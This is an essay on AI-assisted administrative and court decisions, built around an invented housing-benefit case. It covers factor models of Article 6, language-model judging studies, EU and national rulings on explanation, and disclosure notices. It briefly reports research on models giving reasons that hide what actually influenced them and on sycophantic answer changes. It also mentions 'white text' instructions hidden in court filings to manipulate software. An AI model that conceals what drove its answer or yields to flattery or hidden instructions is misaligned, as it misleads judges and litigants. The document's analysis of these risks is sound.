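Ms Lenart's file scored 86 mainly because of her brother's registration and her two changes of employer. This explains what caused the score, but it would be useless as a legal reason, since changing jobs has nothing to do with who belongs to a household. The right kind of reason would be "Your brother lived with you for fourteen months, and his income is above the limit." That statement is false, and she can contest it with a lease.

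Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022) argues that administrative law requires only reasons that justify a decision. An official who refuses a permit does not have to describe what happened in his brain. On this view, publishing a model's weights would not help a citizen who wants to appeal, and an authority that uses AI should meet the same standard of explanation as one that doesn't.

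The legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi object that administrative law is concerned with the reasons the authority actually considered. An official can be questioned about his reasons, but an opaque model has no motives to ask about. In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) reply that the official's private motives don't matter. He speaks for an institution, so the test is whether the institution can justify the decision under the law.

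This reply works well for bound decisions. If the brother did live with Ms Lenart and earned too much, the benefit had to end, whatever the official's motives. It works less well for discretionary decisions, because their lawfulness depends partly on motives. An official who reclaims the full 4,340 euros because he dislikes cleaners acts unlawfully, even if a colleague could write good reasons for reclaiming the same sum. If the official reclaimed everything because of a red score but cites only the protection of public funds in his letter, the letter is also untruthful in the Danish sense. A tool can therefore draft reasons for a discretionary decision only after a person has settled what those reasons are.

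### A factor model of Article 6

One way to avoid the problem is to build a program that reaches its conclusion through legal reasons, so that the two kinds of explanation are the same. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, did this for Article 6 with a factor model based on the Strasbourg Court's own guides for lawyers.

The model follows the way lawyers reason from a case file to a result. Evidence establishes facts, facts determine which factors are present, factors settle issues, and issues settle the outcome. The program starts at the second step, so a user must weigh the evidence and answer 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had access to an interpreter. Each point above the questions has an acceptance condition, a rule stating which answers directly below that point are enough to satisfy it.

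At the top, the program concludes that there was no violation if it can accept all five issues:

no violation = victim AND admissible AND fair and public AND presumed innocent AND minimum defence rights

The issue "fair and public" in turn needs six factors. In Ms Lenart's case, a lawyer who thinks that the city's secret score put her at an unfair disadvantage might fill them in like this:

| Factor under "fair and public" | Answer |
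|---|---|
| The case took a reasonable time | Yes |
| The court was independent and impartial | Yes |
| The proceedings were public | Yes |
| There was equality of arms | No |
| She had access to a court | Yes |
| Legal certainty was upheld | Yes |

AND requires every answer to be yes, so "fair and public" fails and the program reports a violation. It also prints a sentence for each step, so a reader can see that equality of arms decided the case. If that answer were yes and the other four issues held, the result would be no violation.

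The example also shows how much the user has to supply. The user must answer "Was there equality of arms?" without any sub-questions, although that is the whole dispute. Her other good argument, that the national court ignored a decisive document, has no place in the published model because none of the 35 questions concerns the court's reasons. A lawyer could add such a question under "fair and public" without changing the other issues. This is an advantage over retraining a network, but somebody first has to notice that the question is missing.

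### Checking a condition with a pencil

Some acceptance conditions are more complicated. For public proceedings, the model has four questions about grounds for keeping the public out, such as privacy or safety, and two about whether the hearing and the judgment were public. If we combine the first four into "no ground for secrecy", the published condition becomes:

(no ground for secrecy AND public hearing AND public judgment)
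OR (ground for secrecy AND closed hearing AND unpublicised judgment)

We can try it on four invented cases.

| Case | Ground for secrecy | Hearing | Judgment | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benefit dispute | No | Public | Public | Satisfied |
| Benefit dispute behind closed doors | No | Closed | Public | Not satisfied |
| Custody dispute, all in private | Yes | Closed | Private | Satisfied |
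| Custody dispute, judgment read out | Yes | Closed | Public | Not satisfied |

The last row must be wrong. Article 6 lets a court exclude the public from a hearing to protect children or private life, but requires judgment to be "pronounced publicly". Under the condition as printed, a court that closed the hearing for one of these reasons and then pronounced judgment publicly would breach the Convention. The third row is right in some cases, since the Strasbourg Court accepted in *B. and P. v. the United Kingdom* (2001) that judgments about where children should live may stay private.

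The condition may just be a mistake, and the program's tests on real cases did not reveal it. But a lawyer can find it in ten minutes without knowing how to program and can say which part of the rule to repair, which nobody could do with the weights of a neural network.

### Tests on decided cases and with lawyers

Collenette and colleagues tested the Article 6 program on ten cases from an earlier study and 30 new ones, half of them violations. It gave the right result in 39 of the 40, which they report as 97%. (One Russian case is in both sets, so there were really 39 different cases.)

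The mistake came in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, where the researchers incorrectly entered the factor about delays caused by the government. They note that the case was difficult, but the wording of the question may also have contributed. The published question is whether the government caused unreasonable delays, but the program treats the factor as present when the government did *not* cause any. A user who answered the question literally would get the opposite result.

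The 97% is less impressive because the researchers took the factors from judgments that the Court had already written. If a judgment finds that the parties were on an unequal footing, the person entering the factors already knows the answer to the hardest question. The test shows that the model combines the Court's findings much as the Court does, but not that a lawyer with a fresh file would enter the same findings. Collenette and colleagues make a similar criticism of machine-learning programs that predict outcomes from the facts as presented in a judgment. They add that a judge would have to establish the facts anyway, so answering the model's questions takes her little extra work. That is a fair defence of the model as a structured checklist, but it doesn't justify comparing the model with programs that work from the text alone.

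The lawyers tested a different tool, which helps people find out whether an application would be admissible. Three lawyers who work with the Convention tried a first version, and 14 tried a web version. Most liked it, thought it would save time and found that its explanations justified the result. One wanted a checklist of one or two pages instead of a series of questions, and another wanted references to the key judgments. These are opinions from a questionnaire, so we don't know whether the tool made the lawyers faster or more accurate. The researchers had decided that the full chain of reasoning was too long for laypeople, so when the tool advises against applying, it shows only the branch that led to that advice.

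The admissibility model also shows that such programs need upkeep. The paper dates from January 2023, but three of the model's questions still refer to the six-month time limit, which had ended in February 2022. These questions are easy to correct, but Ms Lenart would have missed her deadline if she had relied on them.

### Letting a program find the factors

Entering 35 answers by hand is slow, so the next step is to have machine learning find the factors in the text. *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) uses a language-processing network to read the description of the facts and mark which factors and issues are relevant to the case. The factor model then supplies the legal structure that connects them to an outcome, but reaching a result also requires determining whether each relevant factor is satisfied.

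Training the network required labelled cases. Over a week, 27 final-year law students labelled 695 Article 6 judgments, working two hours an evening, with the first evening for training. A pilot had shown that the most detailed questions were too much to keep in mind, so the students labelled the five issues and 18 factors at the next, less detailed level. For each factor, they recorded whether it was relevant and, if so, whether it was satisfied.

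How well the students agreed limits what the network can learn. Mumford and colleagues report that on average a student's label matched the majority of the others about 95% of the time. That sounds excellent, but most factors are irrelevant in most cases, and people can agree on that without much thought. Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

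If two students each mark a factor as relevant in 10% of cases at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they instead agree 92% of the time, kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. The students' actual scores were 0.551 for violations and 0.570 for the other cases, a little more than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Mumford and colleagues consider this strong for a task with 23 items, and they may be right. But the trained readers still differed on many labels, and for those it is unclear what a "correct" output from the network would be.

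Sixteen of the students had taken a course on the Convention. They were slightly more reliable than the other eleven (95.6% against 95.1%) and worked more slowly, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The students also had an easier task than the network, because they read the Court's legal reasoning in each judgment, whereas the network has to find the factors in the facts. The network did best on the issues and factors that came up most often, as expected, since it had more examples of them. This makes it less useful to a court that wants help with unusual complaints. A network trained on hundreds of cases about slow trials and none about a hidden score may well fail to identify the main issue in Ms Lenart's application.

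If it does, nobody may ask whether the score put her at a disadvantage. The factor model will then reason correctly from a wrong starting point and print a clear explanation of why there was no violation. The opaque step now comes earlier, where a busy reader is less likely to look. Mumford and colleagues chose their type of network partly because it might highlight the passages behind each factor. A judge could then check the passage before accepting the factor, but as with a summary, she would not see what the network had missed.

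### Language models and Strasbourg doctrine

Language models can handle a whole case, from reading the facts to writing the reasons. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) examined whether legal doctrine constrains these models, as it is supposed to constrain judges. The study used 13 judgments on freedom of assembly under Article 11 of the Convention. The models received the short summary of the facts that the Registry circulates before the Court decides, so the facts were not written with the outcome in mind.

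Each model had to predict whether the Court would find a violation and write the reasons. The researchers tested seven set-ups, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, each with six different amounts of help. The percentages below are averages over all seven.

| Help in addition to the facts | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Outline of the Court's four-stage test | 75% |
| Relevant passages from the Court's guide to Article 11 | 80% |
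| Linked map of legal questions, findings and precedents | 87% |
| Passages and map side by side | 90% |
| Passages and map merged into an outline for the case | 96% |

To prepare the merged outline, GPT-5 listed the questions the case raised, then filled in the evidence and precedents for each, and finally marked which questions were likely to be decisive. It was not supposed to answer the questions.

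Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect, and suggest that legislators could require models to justify decisions in doctrinal terms. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. Explaining the doctrinal test to the models made no significant difference, but giving them the right material did. A court that buys a drafting tool should therefore care more about what the tool retrieves than about whether it is instructed to reason like a lawyer. Retrieval can also make results worse, as when GPT-5 at high effort fell from 85% to 54% after it was given passages from the guide.

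Thirteen cases is also a very small sample. The analysis has 4,914 rows, but they all come from the same 13 judgments, and each judgment accounts for almost eight percentage points of any one model's score. The 73% is hard to interpret as well. If the Court found a violation in ten of the 13 cases, someone who always guessed "violation" would have scored 77%.

According to Engel and colleagues, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 finished their training before the Court decided these cases, so the other models may have been trained on the judgments and memorised them. The researchers reply that a model that simply recalled the answers would not have improved with more help, but the extra material could also have helped it recall them. The two older models were not fully isolated either, since the newer GPT-5 wrote the merged outlines for them. The guide is a 2025 edition, so it may also mention some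 of the 13 judgments.

Language models graded the quality of the reasons on criteria such as legal accuracy, depth and use of precedent. Some of these models had also written the reasons. Reasons written with retrieval got higher grades, especially for precedents and sources, which is unsurprising because retrieval supplies the citations.

The grades for the models' reasons were only weakly related to whether the predicted outcomes were correct. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one had the better overall grade about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 13 outcomes right and Gemini 3 Pro got five, yet their reasons received almost the same grade (0.61 out of 1). Some of the wrong predictions may have been defensible on a short summary of the facts. Still, a judge learns very little from a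 well-argued draft by such a model about whether its conclusion is correct.

### Formalist models and sympathetic defendants

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 American federal judges from an earlier experiment, using a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had reacted in much the same way, while the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Various prompts failed to make the model behave more like the judges.

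GPT-4o dates from 2024, but later work suggests the same. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner discussed a further experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner does not see this as a clear victory for the models. Students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

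Many people would want a model to ignore sympathy in a bound decision, since whether the brother belonged to the household should not depend on how likeable Ms Lenart is. The discretionary reclaim is different, because the law makes her low income and her brother's illness relevant. The war crimes experiment doesn't show how a model would treat these factors, since the defendant's sympathetic features had no legal relevance there. A model that rightly ignores irrelevant hardship might also ignore relevant hardship, so courts would need to test for that separately.

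### Reasons written after the fact

Posner's main doubt is that, although models produce plausible legal arguments, "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their ...". A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic provides good evidence for this outside law. Models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint at the answer. When the hint changed their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a court would need evidence of this before relying on their reasons as a record of how they reached a result.

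A standard and strong reply is that judges, too, give reasons that do not reflect how they reached their decisions. In Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's original war crimes experiment, published in 2016, the defendant's characteristics had a large effect on the judges' decisions, and precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention those characteristics. Slosser and Olsen likewise argue that people fit explanations to decisions they have already made, and that this is one of the main reasons the law makes decisions open to review.

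The reply shows that we shouldn't demand a view of the machine's inner workings that we have never had of a judge's, but it doesn't show that machine-written reasons are as useful as a judge's own. Judges sometimes start writing an opinion, find that they cannot make the argument work, and change their minds. Writing therefore tests the decision, though imperfectly, because a determined judge can usually find something to say. If the judge in Ms Lenart's case tells a language model to draft reasons for dismissing the claim, she will get them without effort and may never discover that she could not have written them herself.

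Courts do not always accept late reasons from human officials either. In *Ermakov*, an English case from 1996, Westminster council refused to house a family because it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them in Greece. Once the case was in court, an official gave a different reason, that it would have been reasonable for the family to stay in Greece even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal did not allow the council to substitute the new reason. German law is more generous and lets an authority supply missing reasons while the case is before the administrative courts. This rule becomes riskier once an authority can generate a polished justification for any challenged decision.

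The parties can exploit the same flexibility. Engel and colleagues expect lawyers to write submissions that trigger a favourable assessment from the court's model. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, supports this worry. In a 2023 study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that models often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. Although sympathetic defendants did not sway GPT-4o, a clever legal argument could still do so.

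A phrase that works on a court's model will work in every case the model handles, whereas wording that helps a good lawyer persuade one human judge may not persuade another. The city, which appears in court every week, is also much more likely than Ms Lenart to find out which phrases work on the model. Before adopting a tool, a court could test for this by taking a closed case, keeping the facts and law the same, rewriting one side's argument more or less skilfully, and seeing how often the outcome in the draft changes.

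### A blind test for administrative decisions

Slosser and Olsen, together with Thomas Hildebrandt, have proposed a way to find out whether machine-written reasons are good enough. They call it an administrative Turing test, after the computer scientist Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether a questioner can tell its answers from a person's. As Verfassungsblog describes it, the procedure has four steps:

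1. An official and a program each draft a decision, with reasons, in the same case.
2. A senior civil servant receives both drafts without knowing who wrote which.
3. She picks the more convincing draft, finalises it and signs it.
4. The final decision goes into the data from which the program learns.

Because the proposal hides which draft the computer wrote, the reviewer can't defer to the computer. She also sees two versions of the case, so she may notice a fact that appears in only one. The benefit of hiding the author could be modest, though, since people in the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert.

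If she chose the program's drafts about as often as the officials', this would show that the program's reasons meet the standard the authority already applies to its staff. Establishing even that would take a fair number of cases. If she picks the program's draft in 50 cases out of 100, her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 60%. Narrowing this to five points either way takes about 400 cases, each with a full human draft. An authority that ran the test on every file would save no drafting time, so it would probably test only a sample.

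Verfassungsblog acknowledges several limits to the test. It suits large numbers of similar cases that officials decide on paper using past practice, such as applications for certain benefits, but it is less clear that it works for harder cases. Citizens may not trust a machine's explanation even if it is word for word what an official would have written. Today's reasons may also be too thin, in which case the test would entrench a low standard. In Ms Lenart's city, for example, a program that had learnt to write "the composition of your household has changed" would do well on the test.

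A more basic weakness is that the reviewer chooses the more convincing draft, which need not be the correct one. The grades in the Article 11 study suggest how much a draft's persuasiveness can differ from its correctness. Because her choices become training data, the program would gradually learn what convinces her, including any preference she has for confident wording or familiar outcomes. Passing the test also does not show what caused the program's conclusion. That may be acceptable for a bound decision that a court can review in full, but not for a discretionary one.

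The authority could fix some of this by mixing in closed cases with a known answer and letting the reviewer reject both drafts. The reviewer would also need the case file. In Ms Lenart's case, the official and the program would both have started from the population register, and both drafts would probably have ended her benefit. A reviewer who saw only those drafts would have picked the better-written one, even though both were wrong.

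## What the parties must be told and be able to challenge

Ms Lenart knew where her brother lived, which the population register did not show. She could have brought the official her brother's lease if she had known that the registration was almost the whole case against her.

"Transparency" covers three duties here. The city should tell her that it used a model, explain how the model affected her case, and let her answer before it decides. It can do any one of these without the others. A line under the letter reading "prepared with the help of AI" would disclose the tool but give her nothing to argue against. An explanation on request doesn't help someone who has never heard of the model. The official did let her answer when he asked about her brother, but she didn't know about the red 86, so she relied on her word instead of giving him documents.

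A chance to respond is also more useful before a decision than after it, when a tenant's benefit, for example, may already have stopped. Section 28 of the German Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an authority to let people comment on the relevant facts before it interferes with their rights.

### An explanation that someone can use

The leading EU ruling on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile operator refused her a phone contract for 10 euros a month because a credit agency, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy. The agency cited trade secrets and told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should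 get the formula, her value for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the agency's account.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. The system's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining. One acceptable method may be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For Ms Lenart, that would mean giving her the score she would have had without her brother's registration.

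This standard works well for someone who wants to respond to the score, but less well for someone who suspects that the explanation is false. CK had reason to be suspicious, because the score she received contradicted the refusal. She can demand an explanation of that difference, but she can't test the answer herself without something like the expert's list. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

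The right to an explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Since SCHUFA, whether a decision is covered depends on how strongly officials draw on the score, so Ms Lenart might have to prove how they use the model before the city has to explain it. She could get the score itself more easily through the general right of access to personal data, which doesn't depend on Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated CK's credit profile as obtainable in this way. But Ms Lenart would have to know that the score existed, and getting it could take years. CK had a final Austrian ruling in her favour from October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025.

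### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation when an authority or company bases a decision on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if a human signed the decision, so the person does not have to prove that it was automated. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 26(11) also requires the authority or company to tell people that they are subject to such a system, even if it only assists in the decision.

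This would suit Ms Lenart well, but the city could try to comply with one sentence: "The system selected your file for review." That describes the model's role but omits the registration. Article 86 also applies only after a decision, contains no right to contest it, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It is also unclear whether she could use it yet, because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, and the rules for Annex III systems have been postponed.

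The article could also apply to courts, since some of the tools judges use are high-risk. A court would probably reply that it based its judgment on the file, not the summary. In Ms Lenart's case, that would be formally correct but rather misleading.

### When the authority has the software and the citizen doesn't

National courts have gone further than this. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on the use of AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen from sources such as livestock farms will settle on protected nature areas. Authorities used the results to grant permits. The court saw a risk that the program would be a black box to people challenging a permit, who could not check the choices, data and assumptions behind the result and would therefore be in a weaker position than the authority in court. It required the government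 to publish all three in full, in good time and without being asked. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, an article on automated decisions in environmental law, complained that legal journals had discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but overlooked this part. By then, the Dutch Supreme Court had applied similar reasoning to automated valuations of homes for tax purposes.

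SyRI was closer to Ms Lenart's case. It linked government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly so that cheats could not adapt, and the law did not require it to tell people individually when it made a risk report about them. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention. The secrecy weakened the state's defence because the judges could not verify its description of how SyRI worked. They did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It was enough that the report significantly affected a person's private life, even though an official still had to investigate.

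Italy's Council of State ruled in 2019 on a program that had assigned newly hired teachers to schools. Some teachers had been sent far from home while colleagues with lower rankings got better posts. The court held that the procedure was defective simply because nobody could understand how the program had distributed the posts. An authority must be able to state the program's technical rule as a legal rule, and a judge must be able to review that rule in full. In a later ruling that year, the court rejected the software companies' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies its product for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

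The French Constitutional Council set a similar limit in 2018. An authority that lets an algorithm decide alone must understand and control it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The Council also ruled that authorities cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without their control and validation. This rule does not exclude a model that stays fixed after training, but the duty to explain still applies. French law also covers decisions that an algorithm only partly determines. Subject to some exceptions, the decision must mention the algorithm, and on request the authority must disclose how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, the data it used and their source, the parameters and any weights as applied to that person, and the operations it carried out.

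The Italian position on trade secrets seems better suited to public authorities than the case-by-case weighing in *Dun & Bradstreet*, because a city chooses its supplier and can make disclosure a condition of the purchase. CK had no such influence on the contract between the operator and the credit agency.

The worry that disclosure will help people cheat deserves more sympathy. If Ms Lenart's city publishes that a second registered adult raises the score, a household that wants to hide an earner will avoid registering him. But the statute already makes household income decisive, so anyone planning to cheat can work this out. A city could publish the factors and withhold the exact weights and the threshold from the public, while still telling each flagged person what counted against them. This would weaken deterrence a little. The court that reviews the city's decisions should see everything,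 including the weights and the threshold.

### Expert report or clerk's note?

Judges traditionally keep their preparation private, and the Strasbourg Court has not yet decided what they must reveal about an AI tool. Arguments about disclosure therefore have to rely on the Court's cases on other material that may influence judges.

The parents in *Mantovanelli* received the medical expert's report and could criticise it in court. The Strasbourg Court found that this came too late and that nothing about the expert's work had made it impractical to involve them earlier. If an AI-generated summary is like an expert report, the parties should be able to correct it before the judge relies on it.

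In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a cantonal court sent the Swiss Federal Court comments on an appeal, and the appellant never saw them. The Strasbourg Court found against the government even though the comments contained nothing new, because it considered that the parties should decide whether a document calls for a reply. In *Reinhardt and Slimane-Kaïd v. France* (1998), a reporting judge's report and draft judgment went to the advocate-general, a law officer who advises France's Court of Cassation, but not to the defendants. The Court held that this imbalance made the proceedings unfair.

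*Kress v. France* (2001) shows that a party's lack of access to an opinion can be easier to justify when it is shared equally. Marlène Kress was suing a hospital. At the Conseil d'État hearing, a member of the court called the Government Commissioner gave an independent opinion on how to decide the case. Kress complained that she had not seen it beforehand and could not speak after him. The Strasbourg Court rejected this complaint because neither her opponent nor the judges had seen the opinion either, her lawyer could ask for its general direction in advance, and she could reply in a written note before the judges decided. But the Court did find a violation because the Commissioner had joined the judges' private deliberations after publicly taking a side, which could make the losing party doubt the judges' neutrality.

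The best authority for secrecy is *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013). The reporting judge's draft again went to an adviser of this kind and not to the applicant, but this time the Strasbourg Court rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It regarded the draft as an internal working document, written by a member of the domestic court and covered by the secrecy of deliberations, so the parties had no right to discuss it.

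A defender of secrecy can say that the six-page summary in Ms Lenart's case is more like the draft than the medical report. They can point out that it contains nothing from outside the file, which the judge can read herself, whereas the medical expert answered a question the judges could not answer alone. They can add that no party has ever had a right to see a clerk's notes. Sharing summaries would also start a second dispute about each one, because every litigant would want their best point on the first page.

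Those who favour sharing the summary can point out that a clerk belongs to the court, owes it confidentiality and can explain what he left out, whereas a company or a ministry may have configured the summariser. The summariser also repeats the same kind of omission in thousands of cases, while a careless clerk makes it in only a few. The parties are good at finding the mistakes that a judge can't see. Ms Lenart's lawyer knows his own evidence and would notice within minutes that the lease is missing. He might also catch manipulation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns English judges about "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document so that software reads them but people don't.

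Secrecy lets judges try out ideas, change their minds and work without pressure. Suppose Ms Lenart's judge asks a chatbot for the best argument that the brother lived elsewhere, finds the argument weak and dismisses the claim. If the parties could read the judge's questions, the losing side would quote them on appeal as proof of doubt, and the judge would soon stop asking for counter-arguments.

It is therefore sensible to show the parties material the court produces routinely before the judge starts to form a view, such as a standard summary of the facts. They need not see what she produces while forming her view or afterwards, such as her questions and the drafts she orders once she has made up her mind. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), Birss uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check their clarity and consistency.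 The parties would probably gain little from reading the chatbot's comments.

A draft that software writes before the judge has decided could influence her more than any summary. Yet *Marc-Antoine* protects drafts from disclosure, and equality of arms helps only if one side can see the draft and the other cannot. A ministry that runs the court's system and can read its outputs or logs would have the same kind of advantage that the advocate-general's access created in *Reinhardt and Slimane-Kaïd*, at least when the state is a party.

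### What judges are asked to disclose

Fikfak and Helfer propose that human rights courts inform the public before using an AI tool, and inform the parties after a tool has assisted with a substantive decision, such as one on admissibility. The table compares their proposal, as published by Verfassungsblog, with two sets of guidance for judges.

| | General information | Information in the individual case |
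|---|---|---|
| Fikfak and Helfer | How the court chose, checked and introduced the tool, and why it trusts the results | At least the type of tool, and whether the court accepted, modified or rejected its recommendation |
| CEPEJ | Documentation of the sources, criteria and methods of a generative model | Which elements of the decision generative AI assisted, with equal access for the parties to AI outputs |
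| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Published guidance and a position statement on how judges use AI | No general duty to describe research or preparatory work |

Fikfak and Helfer's formula works for a tool that makes recommendations. A summary contains no recommendation for a judge to accept or reject, so Ms Lenart would have learned nothing about the lease from a notice in these terms. Their second level also comes too late for Strasbourg because, as they stress, decisions of international human rights bodies are almost always final. An applicant who learns from a single judge's decision that a tool recommended rejection, and that the judge agreed, cannot use that information to challenge the decision.

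Disclosing that a judge rejected a recommendation also has a drawback. The losing party will ask why the machine was wrong, and judges may follow the tool to avoid the question. CEPEJ rejects any duty to justify departures, but it does want specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions, the third duty and the one most disclosure rules omit. It also supports a right to know which elements AI assisted. That is simple for a transcript or a summary, but a judge who has worked through several drafts with a chatbot could not honestly list those elements.

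The English rule is the least demanding. Wiggin's *AI and the judiciary*, a law firm's commentary, interprets it to mean that a judge who follows the guidance need not necessarily disclose her use of AI. Judges must, however, always read the underlying documents. An undisclosed summary can't do much harm if they do, though it won't save much time either. The parties have no way of finding out if a judge hasn't read them. The guidance also encourages judges to ask unrepresented litigants who seem to have used a chatbot what checks they made, but litigants have no matching right to ask the judge. One can defend this difference because judges give reasons and face appeals, although the appeal court declined to hear Ms Lenart.

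Courts need not announce every use of AI. If every judgment carried a notice that software had corrected the spelling, people would stop reading such notices. A Council of Europe overview of AI in courts, much like the AI Act, distinguishes ancillary administrative tools from those that help judges with the facts and the law. France offers a way to disclose a tool while keeping deliberations secret. In 2020 its Constitutional Council accepted that universities may protect their admissions panels' deliberations, but required them to publish the criteria afterwards and state how far they had used algorithms.

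### A notice for Ms Lenart

The city should write before it decides. In this specimen the score of 55 is invented, like the rest of the case.

> **We are reviewing your housing benefit**
>
> Dear Ms Lenart,
>
> We are considering whether to end your housing benefit and ask you to repay 4,340 euros. We have not decided yet. Please reply by 24 March. We will keep paying you until we decide.
>
> **Why we opened your file**
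>
> Each month a computer model scores every claim from 0 to 100, and an official checks claims that score 80 or more. Yours scored 86. The main reasons are that your brother has been registered at your address for fourteen months and that you changed employer twice. Without his registration, your score would have been 55. The score does not prove anything. When registration is the main reason for a high score, the model is wrong about half the time.
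>
> **What we need to know**
>
> You told us that your brother stayed for eleven weeks and then moved out. A copy of his lease, a bill or a letter from the hospital would help us confirm this. Your changes of employer do not affect whether he belongs to your household.
>
> **If we find that he did live with you**
>
> We can still choose to reclaim all, part or none of the money. Please tell us about your income, your health and anything else we should consider.
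>
> **How to answer**
>
> You can write to, phone or visit the official named below, who can decide in your favour. You can also ask for the data we used and have mistakes corrected.

The city could generate most of this notice automatically from the record of the score, provided that it takes the factors from the scoring model and doesn't have a language model guess at them. The official would add the paragraph on what he needs to know. The notice doesn't mention the language model that will later draft the decision, because Ms Lenart can contest anything in the decision letter, and a paragraph about drafting software would distract her from the lease.

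The administrative court could send a much shorter notice to both sides, with the summary attached:

> Software prepared this summary of the case file. The judge will have both the summary and the file when she studies your case. If the summary omits or misstates an important document, please send us the page number and one sentence explaining the problem within two weeks.

The limit of one sentence per document should keep the parties from rearguing the whole case. Ms Lenart's lawyer would need to write only, "The summary omits the brother's lease on page 212."

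## Whether judge and tool together do better

A notice lets Ms Lenart's lawyer correct one summary, but it can't show whether the summariser improves the court's decisions over thousands of cases. The usual standard for that is complementarity, which means the human and the tool together do better than either alone.

Suppose a judge decides 100 yes-or-no cases on her own and gets 85 right. A tool decides the same cases and gets 80 right.

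| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 70 | 15 |
| Judge wrong | 10 | 5 |

Now the judge sees the tool's answers before she decides. She has a reason to reconsider only in the 25 cases where she and the tool disagree. Depending on how often she picks the right side in those cases, she gets between 70 and 95 cases right overall. She and the tool achieve complementarity if she gets at least 86 right.

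How much a judge can gain from a tool depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose a judge decides 85 of 100 cases correctly. If a tool gets 84 right but its 16 mistakes include all 15 of hers, it cannot help her correct any of them. A tool that gets only 70 right could help her a lot if it is right in ten of the cases she gets wrong and she can tell which ones they are.

A court may not need complementarity, where judge and tool together do better than either alone. If the law requires a human judge, what matters in practice is whether she decides better with the tool than without it, even if the tool alone would do better still. The comparison with the tool alone matters more in a benefits office, where a statute might allow full automation and someone has to show that the official contributes more than formal approval.

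### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research on AI in criminal courts into three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A favorable answer to one question does not settle the next.

Predictive quality is the easiest to study, but it is easy to overstate. If 5% of arrested people commit a new crime, a tool that always predicts "no new crime" is right 95% of the time but doesn't help the judge identify the other 5%. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. According to one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six American pretrial tools, including the one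 tested in Dane County, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Few studies report whether the scores are well calibrated.

A tool with a respectable score may still be worse than the judge. She can see things that are not in the database, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but she also reacts to things that predict nothing. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found in a 2018 study that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. They estimated that their algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained to imitate the judges would have reduced crime, presumably because it applied their general policy more consistently than they did.

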